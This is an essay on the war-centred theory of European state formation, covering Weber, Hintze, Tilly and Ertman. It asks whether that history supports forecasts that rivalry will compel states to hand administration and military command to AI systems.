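# War, rivalry and the state: does the history of state formation support forecasts that states will be compelled to automate?

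## What does it mean to say that rivalry forces states to change?

According to the bellicist theory, modern governments came to have standing armies, permanent taxes and salaried officials mainly because states prepared for and fought wars. The German historian Otto Hintze gave an early version of the theory, and the American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known one. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, made the related claim that states with no authority above them must keep up with successful rivals or suffer for it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now expect the same pressure to act on governments again. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that competition between states will push governments to give AI systems work that officials and officers now do.

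The answer depends a good deal on what "forced" means and what counts as handing over work. It also depends on some older terms that scholars of the state use in fairly exact senses.

### The state and its officials

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined the state as the organisation that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within its territory. Political scientists use a separate term, state capacity, for what a given state can do, meaning its ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions across its territory. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, tie the term to four jobs that most scholars think any modern state must do: protecting the territory from outside threats, keeping order inside it, running the basic infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. They sort the abilities needed for these jobs into extractive, coercive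 and administrative capacity.

The three support one another. To collect a tax, a government has to reach the people who owe it, keep records of them, trust its own collectors and punish those who do not pay. But a state can be strong in one area and weak in another. Hanson and Sigman cite earlier research in which large militaries were as common in states with weak taxation and administration as in states with strong ones. A large army therefore doesn't show that a state can tax effectively, which matters for a theory in which armies lead to taxes and taxes lead to officials. Hanson and Sigman also warn against assuming that a government lacks a power because it chooses not to use it. Similarly, a ministry without an automated AI system may be unable to build one, or may have considered one and decided against it.

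Bureaucratization means replacing nobles, tax contractors and office-owners with salaried, appointed officials who work by written rules. A noble governed his district because his family held it. A tax contractor paid the ruler an agreed sum and kept whatever he collected beyond it. An office-owner had bought or inherited his post and could often sell it.

The officials who replaced them look quite different, at least on paper. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) reproduces Weber's list of ten features. Officials are personally free and owe obedience only in their official duties. They work in a fixed hierarchy, each with a defined area of competence, and hold their posts by contract. They are appointed rather than elected, on the basis of a specialised qualification, which in the fullest case is certified by examination. They draw a fixed salary in money, usually with a pension,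 and the post is their only or main occupation. They can expect a career, with promotion by age or performance. They have no personal right to the post, do not own the means of administration, and work under uniform discipline and supervision.

Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, adds that the modern office runs on files and on general rules that an official can learn, whereas earlier rulers settled matters case by case through privileges and favours. He thought such offices were the exception in history. Even the rulers of large empires carried out their most important measures through personal trustees, companions or court servants whose powers were not precisely defined, and official business was usually a sideline for the people who did it.

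No real administration has every feature on the list. Weber meant it as an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model for comparison with actual cases, and he called it a utopia. So a state bureaucratizes by degrees. A king might employ salaried war commissioners, for example, while still selling judgeships. The list also doesn't include a theory of war, so a reader can accept Weber's description of officials and still doubt that war produced them. According to Sager and Rosser, he saw bureaucracy as the outcome of a long process of rationalization that ran from feudalism through absolutism to the modern state.

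Direct rule is government through the centre's own officials instead of through self-governing local elites. It often accompanies bureaucratization, which is a change in how officials work rather than in how far down the centre's control reaches. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), which tests part of Tilly's theory against changes in European borders from 1490 to 1790, describes the earlier medieval arrangement. Roads were so poor that monarchs left much of the defence of their realms to half-independent vassals, who received in return the right to extract resources from the local population. Indirect rule of this kind prevailed until the French Revolution, even in France.

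In the study of international politics, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy sign treaties, trade and sometimes keep the peace for decades. But a government has no police to call if a neighbour breaks a treaty. In the study of war, command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. These once included scouts, couriers and map tables, and now include radar, satellites and screens.

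### Selection, emulation and adaptation under threat

Suppose a kingdom called Marn relies on its nobles to bring their own men when war comes, and the men go home in autumn. Marn's neighbour, Osk, starts to keep an army all year round and pays for it with a new land tax. A century later, every state in the region has a standing army. This could have happened in at least three ways, which writers often fail to distinguish.

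Perhaps Marn never changed. Osk invaded, won and took over Marn's provinces, and other kingdoms with part-time armies were conquered too. This is selection, in which a population of states changes because rivals conquer or absorb some of them and others survive. It doesn't require any government to reform, or even to understand why Osk won. The pace depends on how often wars occur and how often they destroy a state, so the change is likely to take generations and come in bursts. If selection explains the change, states should disappear from the map, most of those that disappear should lack standing armies, and the survivors should have had theirs before the decisive wars.

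Cederman and colleagues report Tilly's estimate that Europe had about 200 political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Selection would produce such a decline, but we can't infer selection from the decline alone, because territories can also merge through marriage and inheritance. Gorski and Sharma, two critics of Tilly whom Cederman and colleagues discuss, credit dynasties with the decline.

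In another version, Marn survives by copying. Its king watches Osk beat a third kingdom, hires two of Osk's retired colonels, orders a translation of the drill book and sets up a war office on the same plan. This is emulation, the deliberate copying of a practice that appears to have worked for another state. It could take five or ten years in Marn, and other courts might follow at about the same time, so the practice would spread in a wave after a conspicuous victory. Evidence of emulation would include foreign instructors on the payroll, study missions and translated manuals. Copied mistakes would be stronger evidence, for example if soldiers in a warm Marn wore the heavy coats that Osk's soldiers wear because Osk is cold.

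Prussia is a real example of a state adopting another's practice. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), Sweden drew so much from the German lands it had conquered that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Cederman and colleagues recount that Prussia later took up the same strategy. This was a way to make conquered lands pay, so the practice that spreads is not always bureaucracy.

Marn might also have reformed without a model to copy. Suppose reports of Osk's regiments drilling near the border alarm the royal council before Osk has won a battle. Adaptation under threat is a state's own reform in response to danger, whether or not it has a rival's example to follow. Marn's council could found a standing army, but it could equally wall the mountain passes or arm the peasants. Reform can start sooner than under emulation, because the state doesn't have to wait for another's victory,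 but how soon it finishes depends on money and on how hard the nobles resist. Reforms should cluster after scares and lapse when the danger passes, and a safe kingdom on the far side of the region should do nothing.

Selection and emulation both tend to leave states looking alike, whereas adaptation, in which each state works out its own answer to a threat, may leave them with quite different defences. If every kingdom in the region has the same kind of army after a century, adaptation alone is a weak explanation, unless the threat had only one good answer.

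Real episodes combine these routes. Peter the Great's clashes with the Swedes in the 1700s led him to westernize Russia's army, and the new army made it easier to conquer Livonia and eastern Finland. The reform was adaptation, because danger prompted it, but also emulation, because it followed the model of foreign armies. The conquests were a step towards selection, because territory passed to the state that had reformed, although Sweden survived.

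Whether a forecast holds depends heavily on how rivalry is supposed to change states. If it works through selection, the forecast holds only where states disappear at an appreciable rate. If it works through emulation, states need a visible success to copy. Adaptation requires only a danger that governments take seriously, but it also gives the least reason to expect them all to respond in the same way.

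### What "forced" can mean

Marn could also have kept its army as it was and allied with Osk's enemies. Waltz distinguished internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it looks for allies. Cederman and colleagues point out that states too weak to arm themselves relied on defensive alliances or on terrain that slowed an invader. So rivalry can put a government under strong pressure without pushing it towards any particular reform.

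The claim that rivalry forced Marn to raise a standing army might mean that Marn would otherwise have ceased to exist. Or it might mean that Marn would have suffered badly if it had refused, for example by losing a province, paying a yearly tribute and seeing its merchants leave. On the weakest reading, it means only that the king and his council believed they had no choice.

Each of these readings needs different evidence. To show that refusal meant destruction, a historian has to find states that refused and check that they went under. A refuser that lasted for centuries counts heavily against the claim. If the claim is only that refusal did serious harm, refusers may survive, and the historian has to compare their losses with the burdens of reform. A peacetime army, for example, costs money every year and may overthrow the king. If the claim is about what rulers believed, the historian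 needs letters and council minutes, together with some independent check on whether the danger was real.

The belief that a state has no choice deserves suspicion as well as attention. A general who wants more regiments has reason to tell the king that there is no choice, and a king who wants to tax the nobles has reason to repeat it to them. A false belief can also become true. Suppose Osk wanted its army only to put down rebels. Marn arms out of fear, Osk's generals notice and double their regiments, and ten years later each kingdom really does face the danger its rulers had at first imagined.

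Selection by definition involves destruction, while emulation and adaptation can result from belief alone. An author who writes that states "must" change may mean any of these, or more than one. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, write that countries which rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might be at a significant disadvantage, which would leave them worse off but not necessarily destroy them. Elsewhere they write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who do not. This could mean that a state is conquered, or only that one minister replaces another.

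### Degrees of automation

"Handing work to AI" is just as vague unless one specifies who makes the decision. A machine may advise, act once a human approves, or act without case-by-case approval.

When a machine advises, a person still chooses what to do. In a tax office, a program might rank the year's returns by how suspicious they look, and an inspector would decide which to investigate. In an army, a program might propose three routes for a supply convoy, and the commander would pick one or ignore them all.

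A machine that acts on approval prepares the whole decision and carries it out once a person approves it. A welfare agency's system could work out what a claimant is owed and draft the letter, then release the payment once a clerk signs. An air-defence system could select an incoming aircraft and compute the interception, then launch a missile once an officer presses the button.

When a system acts without case-by-case approval, people make their decisions beforehand. Officials set the rules for a system that issues thousands of speeding fines, and no official looks at a fine unless the driver appeals. A ship's crew switches a defensive gun to automatic, and the gun then fires at incoming missiles with no further order. People are still responsible for setting the rules and for switching the gun to automatic, but they do not make the individual decisions.

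The boundaries are less firm in practice than on paper. A clerk who must sign 400 payments a day approves them in name only, and a commander who has followed the program's advice every time for two years may have stopped choosing. The degree can also differ within a state. A government might let machines issue its fines but only advise its generals. Buying an AI system is therefore weak evidence that a government has handed over any decisions. To judge that, one has to know what the officials and officers who work with the system still decide.

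The automation forecast is the prediction that rivalry will compel states to move administration and command from people to AI. On this view, AI systems will eventually do this work better than officials and officers, so a state that keeps people in charge will lose ground to rivals that do not.

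## How did Otto Hintze think war shaped the state?

Otto Hintze (1861–1940), who taught constitutional, administrative and economic history at the University of Berlin, concluded that the needs of defence and attack decide a state's form much more than economic and social relations do. He made this argument in "Military Organization and the Organization of the State", a lecture he gave in Dresden on 17 February 1906. It is available in Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (2006).

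Hintze thought conflict between nations had shaped political institutions far more than conflict between classes, and he considered the Marxists of his day one-sided for explaining institutions by class conflict. In his view, pressure from outside had often suppressed quarrels at home or forced the parties to compromise. His example of Rome suggests that a state needs rivals to stay strong as well as to become strong. The republic needed more and more soldiers, so it gave political rights to more and more people, and its institutions were flexible enough to allow this. But once Rome had conquered the whole civilized world, it had no serious rival left, which Hintze gave as one of many reasons for its decline. The army filled up with provincials and later with Germanic recruits, and its old discipline collapsed.

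### From the warrior assembly to the conscript army

Hintze opened by claiming that all state organization began as organization for war. The assembly of warriors was the political assembly, the supreme commander was the head of state, and a man who did not fight had no place in the community. The English sociologist Herbert Spencer had already written much the same in *Military Systems*, a chapter of his *Principles of Sociology*. But Spencer expected societies organized for war to gradually give way to peaceful commercial ones. Hintze replied that commerce had grown enormously over 4,000 years while states had become no less ready to fight.

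He then traced the history of the peoples of western and central Europe through three ages. In the first, the age of tribes and clans, the community and the army were practically the same body. Germanic warriors fought beside their kin and neighbours, and these ties held their formation together, whereas the Romans relied on drill.

The feudal age began when most people had settled to farm. Warfare now required heavy cavalry, and a horseman needed years of training and an expensive horse. Kings had little money, so they granted land in return for mounted service. This created half-independent vassals, through whom kings ruled indirectly. Each lord was sovereign in his own lordship, and the state had neither fixed borders nor exclusive authority over its territory.

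Feudalism declined slowly from about the time of the Crusades. Kings could use paid knights more freely than vassals, so they came to prefer their vassals' money to their service. Preparing for war came to depend on money, and to raise it rulers more often summoned the estates, which were assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns. The demands of war therefore helped representative assemblies grow in the late Middle Ages, although in much of Europe they later helped kings push those assemblies aside.

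Hintze dated his third age, the age of militarism, from the end of the fifteenth century. At first, rulers hired mercenaries for a campaign and then dismissed them, and these troops had no regular place in the state. The estates preferred peace and prosperity to military power. But France and the Habsburgs fought for supremacy in Europe for almost two centuries, and from the middle of the seventeenth century continental rulers kept their armies permanently. Absolute monarchy arrived together with these standing armies. Colonels who had been private contractors became servants of the crown, the king appointed the officers, and paying for the army became the main task of his financial administration.

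The French Revolution and Napoleon brought in the last stage. Armies of citizens overran the old monarchies, which then had to appeal to their own subjects' willingness to fight. Prussia went furthest and made military service universal. Hintze thought a representative constitution was the necessary complement of such an army, because people who carry the burdens of the state eventually acquire rights in it. But he thought history had hardly proved the common claim that universal service and universal suffrage were two sides of one equation. Prussia's own constitution left the army loyal to the king.

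This last stage is also the clearest case of emulation in the lecture. Hintze said Prussia's victories made universal service a political necessity for every great power on the continent. France followed Prussia's example in 1872. Russia's ruler imposed universal service by decree after weighing the strength of other European armies, although it fitted badly with an autocratic constitution. England didn't adopt it, and Hintze thought England was right, because its army mainly fought colonial wars, for which conscripts were unsuitable. The "necessity" therefore applied to states that expected the same kind of war as Prussia.

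### Frontiers and freedom

The English historian J. R. Seeley held that the freedom inside a country is inversely proportional to the political and military pressure on its frontiers. According to Bendix's encyclopedia entry *Hintze, Otto*, Hintze saw Prussia as an illustration of this idea. Seeley's dictum has the form of a mathematical law, but pressure and freedom have no units, so at best it can rank countries.

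Hintze mainly contrasted England with the continental powers. Because the sea protected it, England needed a navy more than a large standing army, and it kept its militia, Parliament and local self-government. After the Revolution of 1688, the small English army was legal only as long as Parliament renewed its approval every year. Continental kings always had an army at hand that they could use against their own subjects, whereas a navy, Hintze pointed out, is of little use against an "internal enemy". He also associated navies with trade, industry and progressive politics, and thought that armies kept some of their feudal character and leaned towards the conservatives.

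Switzerland fits the dictum less well. It lies in the middle of the continent, and its infantry had taught the rest of Europe how to fight, yet it never set up a standing army. Hintze attributed this mainly to its federal and cooperative political system, which he considered incompatible with militarism, and added that the country was neutral and easy to defend. If a political system can prevent a standing army, pressure from abroad doesn't by itself determine whether a state sets one up.

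### How Prussia's war officials became its administrators

Hintze knew the Prussian case best, having edited volumes of documents on Prussia's eighteenth-century administration. Frederick William, the "Great Elector", came to power in Brandenburg in 1640. He also ruled Cleves, near the Rhine, and East Prussia, far away on the Baltic. These territories had little in common except their ruler, and each had its own estates, which expected him to ask before taxing them.

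In his lecture, Hintze placed the struggle over the standing army at the start of the unified state. In 1653 the estates of Brandenburg granted the Elector money for troops for a limited number of years, and in exchange he confirmed the privileges of the nobility. War broke out in the Baltic two years later, and he went on collecting war taxes without waiting for fresh consent. The Elector joined his scattered lands together only after this struggle, and Hintze said that even in the eighteenth century the Prussian state rested more on its army than on its territories.

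War commissaries mustered, paid and fed the army, and Hintze wrote a separate essay about them in 1910. A regular official had duties and rights fixed by law or custom, and a ruler often found it hard to remove him. A commissary had only a commission, an order to carry out a particular task, which the ruler could withdraw at any time. This made him useful in a province where the estates controlled the regular offices. He arrived with the troops to see that they had quarters, fodder and pay. The pay came from taxes, so he began to supervise the tax collectors. He then began to interfere in trade and the running of the towns, because the tax yield depended on both. His commission should have lapsed in peacetime, but he stayed on because the army did.

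The estates lost power without being abolished. The commissaries took over the collection of war taxes, and once the estates no longer controlled the money, they had little to bargain with. In 1723 King Frederick William I merged the central war commissariat with the office that managed the crown's lands to form the General Directory. It ran most of Prussia's internal administration, with chambers under it in the provinces.

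The military origin of Prussia's administration remained visible for a long time. Hintze said that every minister of state also held the title of minister of war, and that tax councillors were also "war councillors". Former officers became provincial councillors and even ministers. Retired sergeants and disabled veterans filled the lower posts wherever possible.

Prussia thus had salaried officials whom the king could dismiss, which is a large part of what Weber meant by bureaucracy. But direct rule was more limited, because the crown left the nobles their social privileges and their authority over the peasants, and in return they supplied its officers. From 1733 each regiment had its own recruiting district, or canton, though the system worked because the captain and the local landlord came from the same class, and often from the same family. The trained men served for about two months a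 year and were home for the harvest. Captains also received a lump sum to recruit and equip their companies and did not have to account for how they spent it.

Hintze knew about this bargain with the nobles, but he still described absolutist governments as having a very firm hold on society. Gustafsson, in *Tidigmodern statsformering* (2013), calls this hold largely a myth. The same collection of short reviews covers William Beik's study of Languedoc, in southern France, where Louis XIV succeeded by cooperating with the local elites and sharing most of the tax revenue with them.

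### Exposed states without bureaucracies, and an island with one

Prussia could illustrate Hintze's thesis well even if it is a poor guide to how other European states developed. Dolman (2004), in *Military Organization and the Prusso-German State*, calls Prussia and Germany from 1640 to 1970 the soundest test of whether military organization shapes political institutions, because one society passed through despotism, constitutional monarchy, fascism and democracy quickly enough that much of its culture stayed constant. Studying a single society is a reasonable way to see how an army and a constitution change together, but it can't show that other states under similar pressure responded as Prussia did, and several did not.

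Poland had dangerous neighbours and open frontiers, but its nobles kept the crown weak and it never acquired a Prussian kind of administration. Hintze, as Bendix reports, argued that the long struggle between France and the Habsburgs, together with the weakness of Germany, left Poland in a power vacuum in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Its great families were free to fight one another, and no strong state developed. If Hintze was right, Poland supports his thesis, because outside pressure was missing when it would have mattered.

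Hungary is harder to explain in this way. Ottoman armies crushed it early in the sixteenth century and occupied part of it for about 150 years, so it almost certainly faced military pressure. Yet its nobles successfully resisted administrative reform, even after the kingdom came under Habsburg protection.

Britain also complicates Hintze's account. Hintze linked its safety to its small army and free constitution, and many later writers assumed that an island with a navy and rich trade could also do without a large bureaucracy. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) showed that eighteenth-century Britain had one. A navy needs dockyards, stores and clerks, and a government that taxes trade needs officials to inspect the goods. Almbjär, who reviews Brewer's book in the Swedish collection, notes that Britons found it comparatively hard to escape their diligent customs officers and tax collectors.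 Britain also borrowed far more effectively than France, although Almbjär complains that Brewer says too little about interest rates and types of loan for readers to check this claim.

Brewer's evidence supports the bellicist theory in general, since Britain's administration grew during the wars that followed 1689. But it counts against Hintze's contrast between absolutist, bureaucratic states on the continent and self-government in England, because Britain had a large bureaucracy and a strong Parliament at the same time. Almbjär reports Brewer's view that Parliament's involvement was the main reason corruption stayed relatively low.

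### Ertman's repair

Thomas Ertman's *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997) still treats war as the driving force but tries to explain why its results differed so much. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Ertman separates two questions that Hintze's contrast had combined. One is whether the ruler governed alone or shared power with an assembly. The other is whether officials were bureaucratic or "patrimonial", meaning that they treated their posts as private property. Combining the answers gives four kinds of state.

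| | Patrimonial administration | Bureaucratic administration |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute ruler** | France, Spain, Portugal, Italy | German states, Denmark |
| **Ruler with a strong assembly** | Poland, Hungary | Britain, Sweden |

Ertman explains why some assemblies survived by looking at local government in the early Middle Ages, following an observation of Hintze's. In England, Scandinavia, Poland and Hungary, on the edges of Charlemagne's former empire, counties governed themselves. Their national assemblies brought together men of different ranks from the same district, who were used to acting together. In the old heartlands of the empire, feudalism had broken up the counties, and nobles, clergy and townsmen sat in separate chambers. Kings found these divided assemblies much easier to overcome.

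He explains the kind of administration a state developed by when it first faced serious military competition. The rulers of France, Spain and Italy faced it in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They borrowed the Church's model of the benefice, which mixed office with property, and raised cash from tax contractors and from officials who advanced money to the crown. These methods worked well at the time. Later wars made reform harder, because a king who urgently needed money sold more offices and could not afford to buy them back. German rulers came under similar pressure only after about 1450. By then they could employ university-trained lawyers, copy better techniques and avoid the French mistakes.

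In countries with strong assemblies, it also mattered whether the assembly or the central administration came first. England had a centralized administration about two centuries before it had a Parliament. Parliament was too late to prevent this administration, so it tried to reform it, and by the late seventeenth century it had largely got rid of tax contractors and privately owned offices. In Poland and Hungary, powerful assemblies came first, and the great nobles who dominated them blocked a royal administration even when the military danger was grave.

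Ertman's revision accounts for Hungary and Britain better than Hintze's contrast does, but it makes the theory less ambitious. War now pushes rulers only to find money and men quickly, and the institutions they build, bureaucratic or not, depend on who can stop them and which methods are available. Ertman leaves out the city-states, Switzerland and the Dutch Republic. Because he uses three factors to explain only four kinds of state, there is some risk that he fitted the explanation to the known results, and the omitted cases would have been a useful check.

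Failure to reform could destroy a state, but it did not always do so, and rarely quickly. Poland's neighbours divided it among themselves at the end of the eighteenth century, a clear case of selection. Hungary survived inside the Habsburg Empire. France kept its privately owned offices until the Revolution, yet it had been one of the strongest powers in Europe for centuries. Even Prussia had archaic public finances by British standards, and had to rebuild its institutions after a military collapse.

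### Hintze as a Prussian

Hintze was an avowed conservative who admired the Prussian monarchy, though Bendix considers his work objective and comparative. Bendix also reports Hintze's view, from a 1915 book, that no nation-state could have succeeded in central Europe without Prussian discipline and centralized authority. Hintze was thus claiming, in the middle of a war, that institutions he supported had been necessary.

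Two German volumes published in 2024 have reopened the question of how far Hintze's politics shaped his theory. In *Welthistoriker und Staatssoziologe*, a review of both, Hübinger (2025) reports that the historian Wolfgang Neugebauer traces Hintze's rejection of parliamentary government to his view of world politics. Until well into the First World War, Hintze believed that only a monarchy with strong officials and a strong army could hold Germany's place among the great powers. The war's outcome counts against this belief, since republican France, with a long land frontier and a civilian president, was among the victors, while the German monarchy fell. France had powerful allies, so this isn't a clean test, but it shows that a continental state could fight a mass war without a king in command.

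Scholars disagree about how much Hintze changed his mind afterwards. In the opening chapter of *Otto Hintzes Staatssoziologie* (Anter and Bruhns, 2024), Bruhns quotes him describing the German state in 1927 as little more than an institution with coercive powers for keeping itself in existence. Neugebauer says that Hintze came to favour large federations on the American model and took an interest in Kant's essay on perpetual peace. Hans-Christof Kraus doubts that his views changed deeply and calls the federal idea a rather blurred ideal. Some of the evidence is hard to find. Bruhns mentions two articles from the spring of 1917 that the editor of Hintze's collected essays left out because of their nationalist tone.

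Ertman, in the other volume, focuses more on Hintze's later writing about representative government. According to Hübinger's summary, Ertman shows that Hintze gave the medieval Catholic Church a key part in the rise of the estates and disagreed with Weber on this point. Hintze also thought that representative government had developed only in the Christian West. Gustafsson explains that, in Hintze's view, this was because only Europe had a lasting system of competing sovereign states founded internally on law, while other civilizations produced despotic world empires. If Hintze was right, war shaped European states as it did partly because law and assemblies were already there, and military competition elsewhere need not have led to the same kind of state.

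## How, according to Charles Tilly, did war make states?

Hintze thought that law and assemblies already existed when military competition reshaped the states of Europe. Charles Tilly (1929–2008) gave war a larger role. He argued that war itself had produced many of the courts and assemblies that restrained European rulers, because rulers conceded them to people whose money and service they needed for war.

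Tilly's best-known line, "War made the state, and the state made war", comes from *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, a volume he edited in 1975. His 1985 essay "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime" explained how this happened, though he admitted that it contained "no evidence worthy of the name". In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he asked why Europeans had lived under such different kinds of state since the year 990, and why nearly all of them ended up with variants of one kind, the national state. By this he meant a fairly centralized organization, with specialized officials, that more or less controls the main means of violence across a large, continuous territory. Its people need not share a language or see themselves as one nation.

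### Protection and its price

Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it, unlike a legitimate protector, who sells shelter from a danger he doesn't control. Tilly thought governments were often racketeers, since they provoked or invented foreign threats, and their own soldiers and tax collectors were often the worst threat their subjects faced. For a long time it was also hard to tell a king's men from criminals. Kings hired bandits to raid their enemies, and troops often kept robbing without royal permission after a war ended. The line between legitimate and illegitimate force became clear only as royal armies became unified and permanent.

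Tilly took the economics from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for £50 million a year, but collects £75 million in taxes. Lane called the remaining £25 million tribute. Now suppose a merchant pays £10 of those taxes, while his foreign competitors each pay their own princes £15 for the same access to world markets. The merchant has a £5 advantage, a "protection rent", and may well support a prince who overcharges him. Tilly objected that Lane treated taxpayers as customers, as if accepting the punishment for not paying were just another choice.

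### From a lord's war to a tax office

Tilly divided rulers' use of organized violence into four activities. War making meant eliminating or neutralizing rivals outside the ruler's territory. "State making", in Tilly's narrow sense, meant doing the same to rivals inside it. Protection meant dealing with the enemies of the ruler's supporters, and extraction meant acquiring the means to carry out the other three activities.

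The sequence begins with a lord who fights well enough to dominate a sizeable territory. His wars require men, arms, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them, and he has to get these from the population he controls. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent. By 1595 the French debt had reached 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715, it was about 3 billion, equal to about 18 years of royal revenue. The crown needed regular taxes to keep borrowing on this scale, and it relied on great financiers to lend the money and collect many of the taxes.

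Extraction brought the ruler into conflict with local lords, who had armed men of their own. Kings without permanent armies couldn't simply get rid of these lords, because they needed them to bring troops. The Tudors broke up the great English lords' armed bands and razed their fortresses, but they moved more cautiously against the Percys and Dacres, whose private armies on the northern border also kept out the Scots. In France, Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, began disarming the lords in the 1620s by having rebels' castles destroyed, but the crown took another half-century to establish an effective monopoly of force.

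At the same time, rulers allied with landlords, churchmen and financiers, who lent money, supplied skills or helped keep others obedient. In return, rulers protected them against their rivals. This could make other people less safe, for instance when a ruler backed landlords against peasants.

Each activity left an organization behind. Extraction produced tax agencies and account keepers, while standing armies needed supply services and, later, schools. Tilly argued that, other things being equal, the more an activity cost, the larger the "organizational residue" it left. Prussia had a small population and tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours, so it built an immense administration. Even a failed effort could leave a residue, as when Portugal built up a massive structure trying to keep its merchants' competitors in the spice trade out of the Mediterranean.

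These organizations tended to survive the wars that had produced them. Spending and revenue jump during a war and then settle above their prewar level, which economists call a displacement or ratchet effect. British taxes, for example, rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Debt helps explain this, because governments still owe interest on war loans in peacetime. Governments also found other uses for their revenue. The English had expected their kings to tax them only for war, but Thomas Cromwell's tax bills of 1534 and 1540 established that the crown could ask for money for other reasons.

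New weapons played a limited part in Tilly's account. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that fifteenth-century cannon made small forts vulnerable, and so made large armies and centralized governments worthwhile. Tilly replied that sieges combining artillery and infantry became usual only in the next two centuries, and that engineers had quickly designed fortresses to resist cannon. He accepted a more modest version of Bean's argument, that some kinds of army cost far more than others and that rulers' pursuit of larger and more permanent armies after 1400 drove up their budgets, taxes and staffs.

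### An outcome nobody planned

According to Tilly, these rulers fought to check or defeat their competitors and to enjoy power in a secure or growing territory, not to create national states. A king who needed money for a campaign might seize a banker's fortune, sell crown land or plunder a neighbour. These methods worked in the short run, but he could not sell the same land twice. In the long run he needed lenders who trusted him and taxes that came in every year. Steps he took for sensible reasons could leave his successors with an administration that nobody had designed.

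Rivalry made rulers urgently need money and soldiers, which was enough to produce bureaucracy even if they didn't think it was a good idea. This is a weaker kind of compulsion than a choice between reform and destruction, but it could change a state more than its ruler would have agreed to if he had foreseen the result.

Direct rule also developed piecemeal. Early modern monarchs could not afford enough officials to reach every village, so they governed through magnates such as Prussian landlords and English justices of the peace. These magnates had wide discretion in their own districts and might side with a rebellion. Tilly describes rulers dividing them, crushing some and buying off others with tax exemptions and honorific offices. Governments reduced their dependence on magnates by placing their own officials in local communities and by creating police forces that were separate from the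 army and answered to the central government. The main example in Tilly's 1990 book is the French Revolution, which replaced the old provincial intermediaries with a uniform system of departments, each run from 1800 by a prefect appointed in Paris.

### What subjects got in return

People resisted these demands, and their resistance changed the states that rulers built. A king can send soldiers to seize a farmer's horse, but to tax thousands of people every year he must know what they own, and they have good reason to hide it. It is often easier to offer them something in return. Tilly argued that when ordinary people resisted vigorously, authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, and that these concessions limited how later rulers could make war and raise money.

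The crisis of Charles I illustrates the mechanism. Charles had governed England without Parliament since 1629, partly by extending "ship money", a naval levy on the coast, to the inland counties. Then the Scots rebelled against his religious policy and he could not pay for an adequate army. He called a Parliament in April 1640, but its members wanted to discuss their grievances before granting money, and he dismissed it after three weeks. By the autumn a Scottish army was occupying the north of England and he had agreed to pay its expenses, so he had to call another Parliament. Its members made him accept a law requiring Parliament to meet at least once every three years, and they abolished ship money.

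Charles I gave way because he needed money, could not get enough of it by force and faced people who could act together. Tilly observed that popular action achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined it. The gentry's mobilization against Charles gave the revolution of 1640 a far greater effect on political institutions than any rebellion under the Tudors had.

Concessions didn't necessarily make a state weaker. Britain, where Parliament voted the taxes, was taxing at almost three times the French level by the Napoleonic Wars. Parliament explains only part of this difference, because Britain was also highly commercial, and trade is easier to tax than land.

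In *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly extended the argument to mass armies. A government that wanted to conscript a whole generation of young men, and to tax ordinary households to equip them, had to bargain with far more people than a king who hired mercenaries on credit. Over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments began to provide pensions, schooling and other services as well as courts and parliaments. Tilly concluded that much of what we call citizenship consists of bargains between rulers and ruled over the means of state action, above all the means of war.

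He also described what happens when the bargaining is missing. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron, often the United States or the Soviet Union. Their rulers had less need to negotiate with taxpayers, and Tilly thought this was why their armies so easily overshadowed every other institution. He offered this as a broad contrast and did not test it. In his theory, then, war benefits subjects only as long as rulers depend on them, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials.

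### Three paths to the national state

Rulers bargained with whoever held the resources, and these people differed greatly across Europe. In the 1990 book, Tilly therefore distinguished three paths. *A Millennium of European State Formation* (1995), a review essay, associates the coercion-intensive path with territorial monarchies and the capital-intensive path with city-states. On the third path, capitalized coercion, rulers brought cities and their capital into a larger territorial state and used them productively, whereas other rulers had merely controlled cities and drained their wealth.

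Russia, which had few large towns and little commercial wealth to borrow, took the coercion-intensive path. The tsars gave land to men who served them in war and helped these men keep the peasants on it, which required much force. A commenter on a blog post about Tilly by Martoccio, a historian of early modern Europe, suggested that this was a second-best strategy. A ruler can bargain more easily with a few organized merchants than with many scattered peasants, who have little cash to offer and nobody to speak for them.

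The Dutch Republic is the usual example of the capital-intensive path, although it was a federation of provinces rather than a city-state. Its merchants could finance fleets and hire soldiers, and they largely ran the government that protected them. Tilly found it remarkable that Holland could levy high taxes with such a small fiscal administration.

England represents capitalized coercion. It could draw on landowners and a rural population as well as London's merchants and lenders, and both groups had a voice in Parliament. But Tilly's 1985 essay describes England, like Holland, as a rich commercial country that needed only a relatively small fiscal apparatus. That description doesn't fit Brewer's account of eighteenth-century Britain, which employed a large, professional staff to collect excise taxes on goods such as beer. *A Millennium of European State Formation* cites a 1994 chapter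 in which Ertman argued against Tilly that a highly developed market economy tends to have a larger and more sophisticated tax administration. If so, commerce may make each pound easier to collect while giving the government reason to employ more collectors.

The three kinds of state coexisted for centuries. Tilly thought capitalized coercion eventually prevailed because wars grew larger, which gave the advantage to states that could keep standing armies, and above all to those with large rural populations, capitalists and a fairly commercial economy. These states set the terms on which other states had to fight.

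### How many states disappeared?

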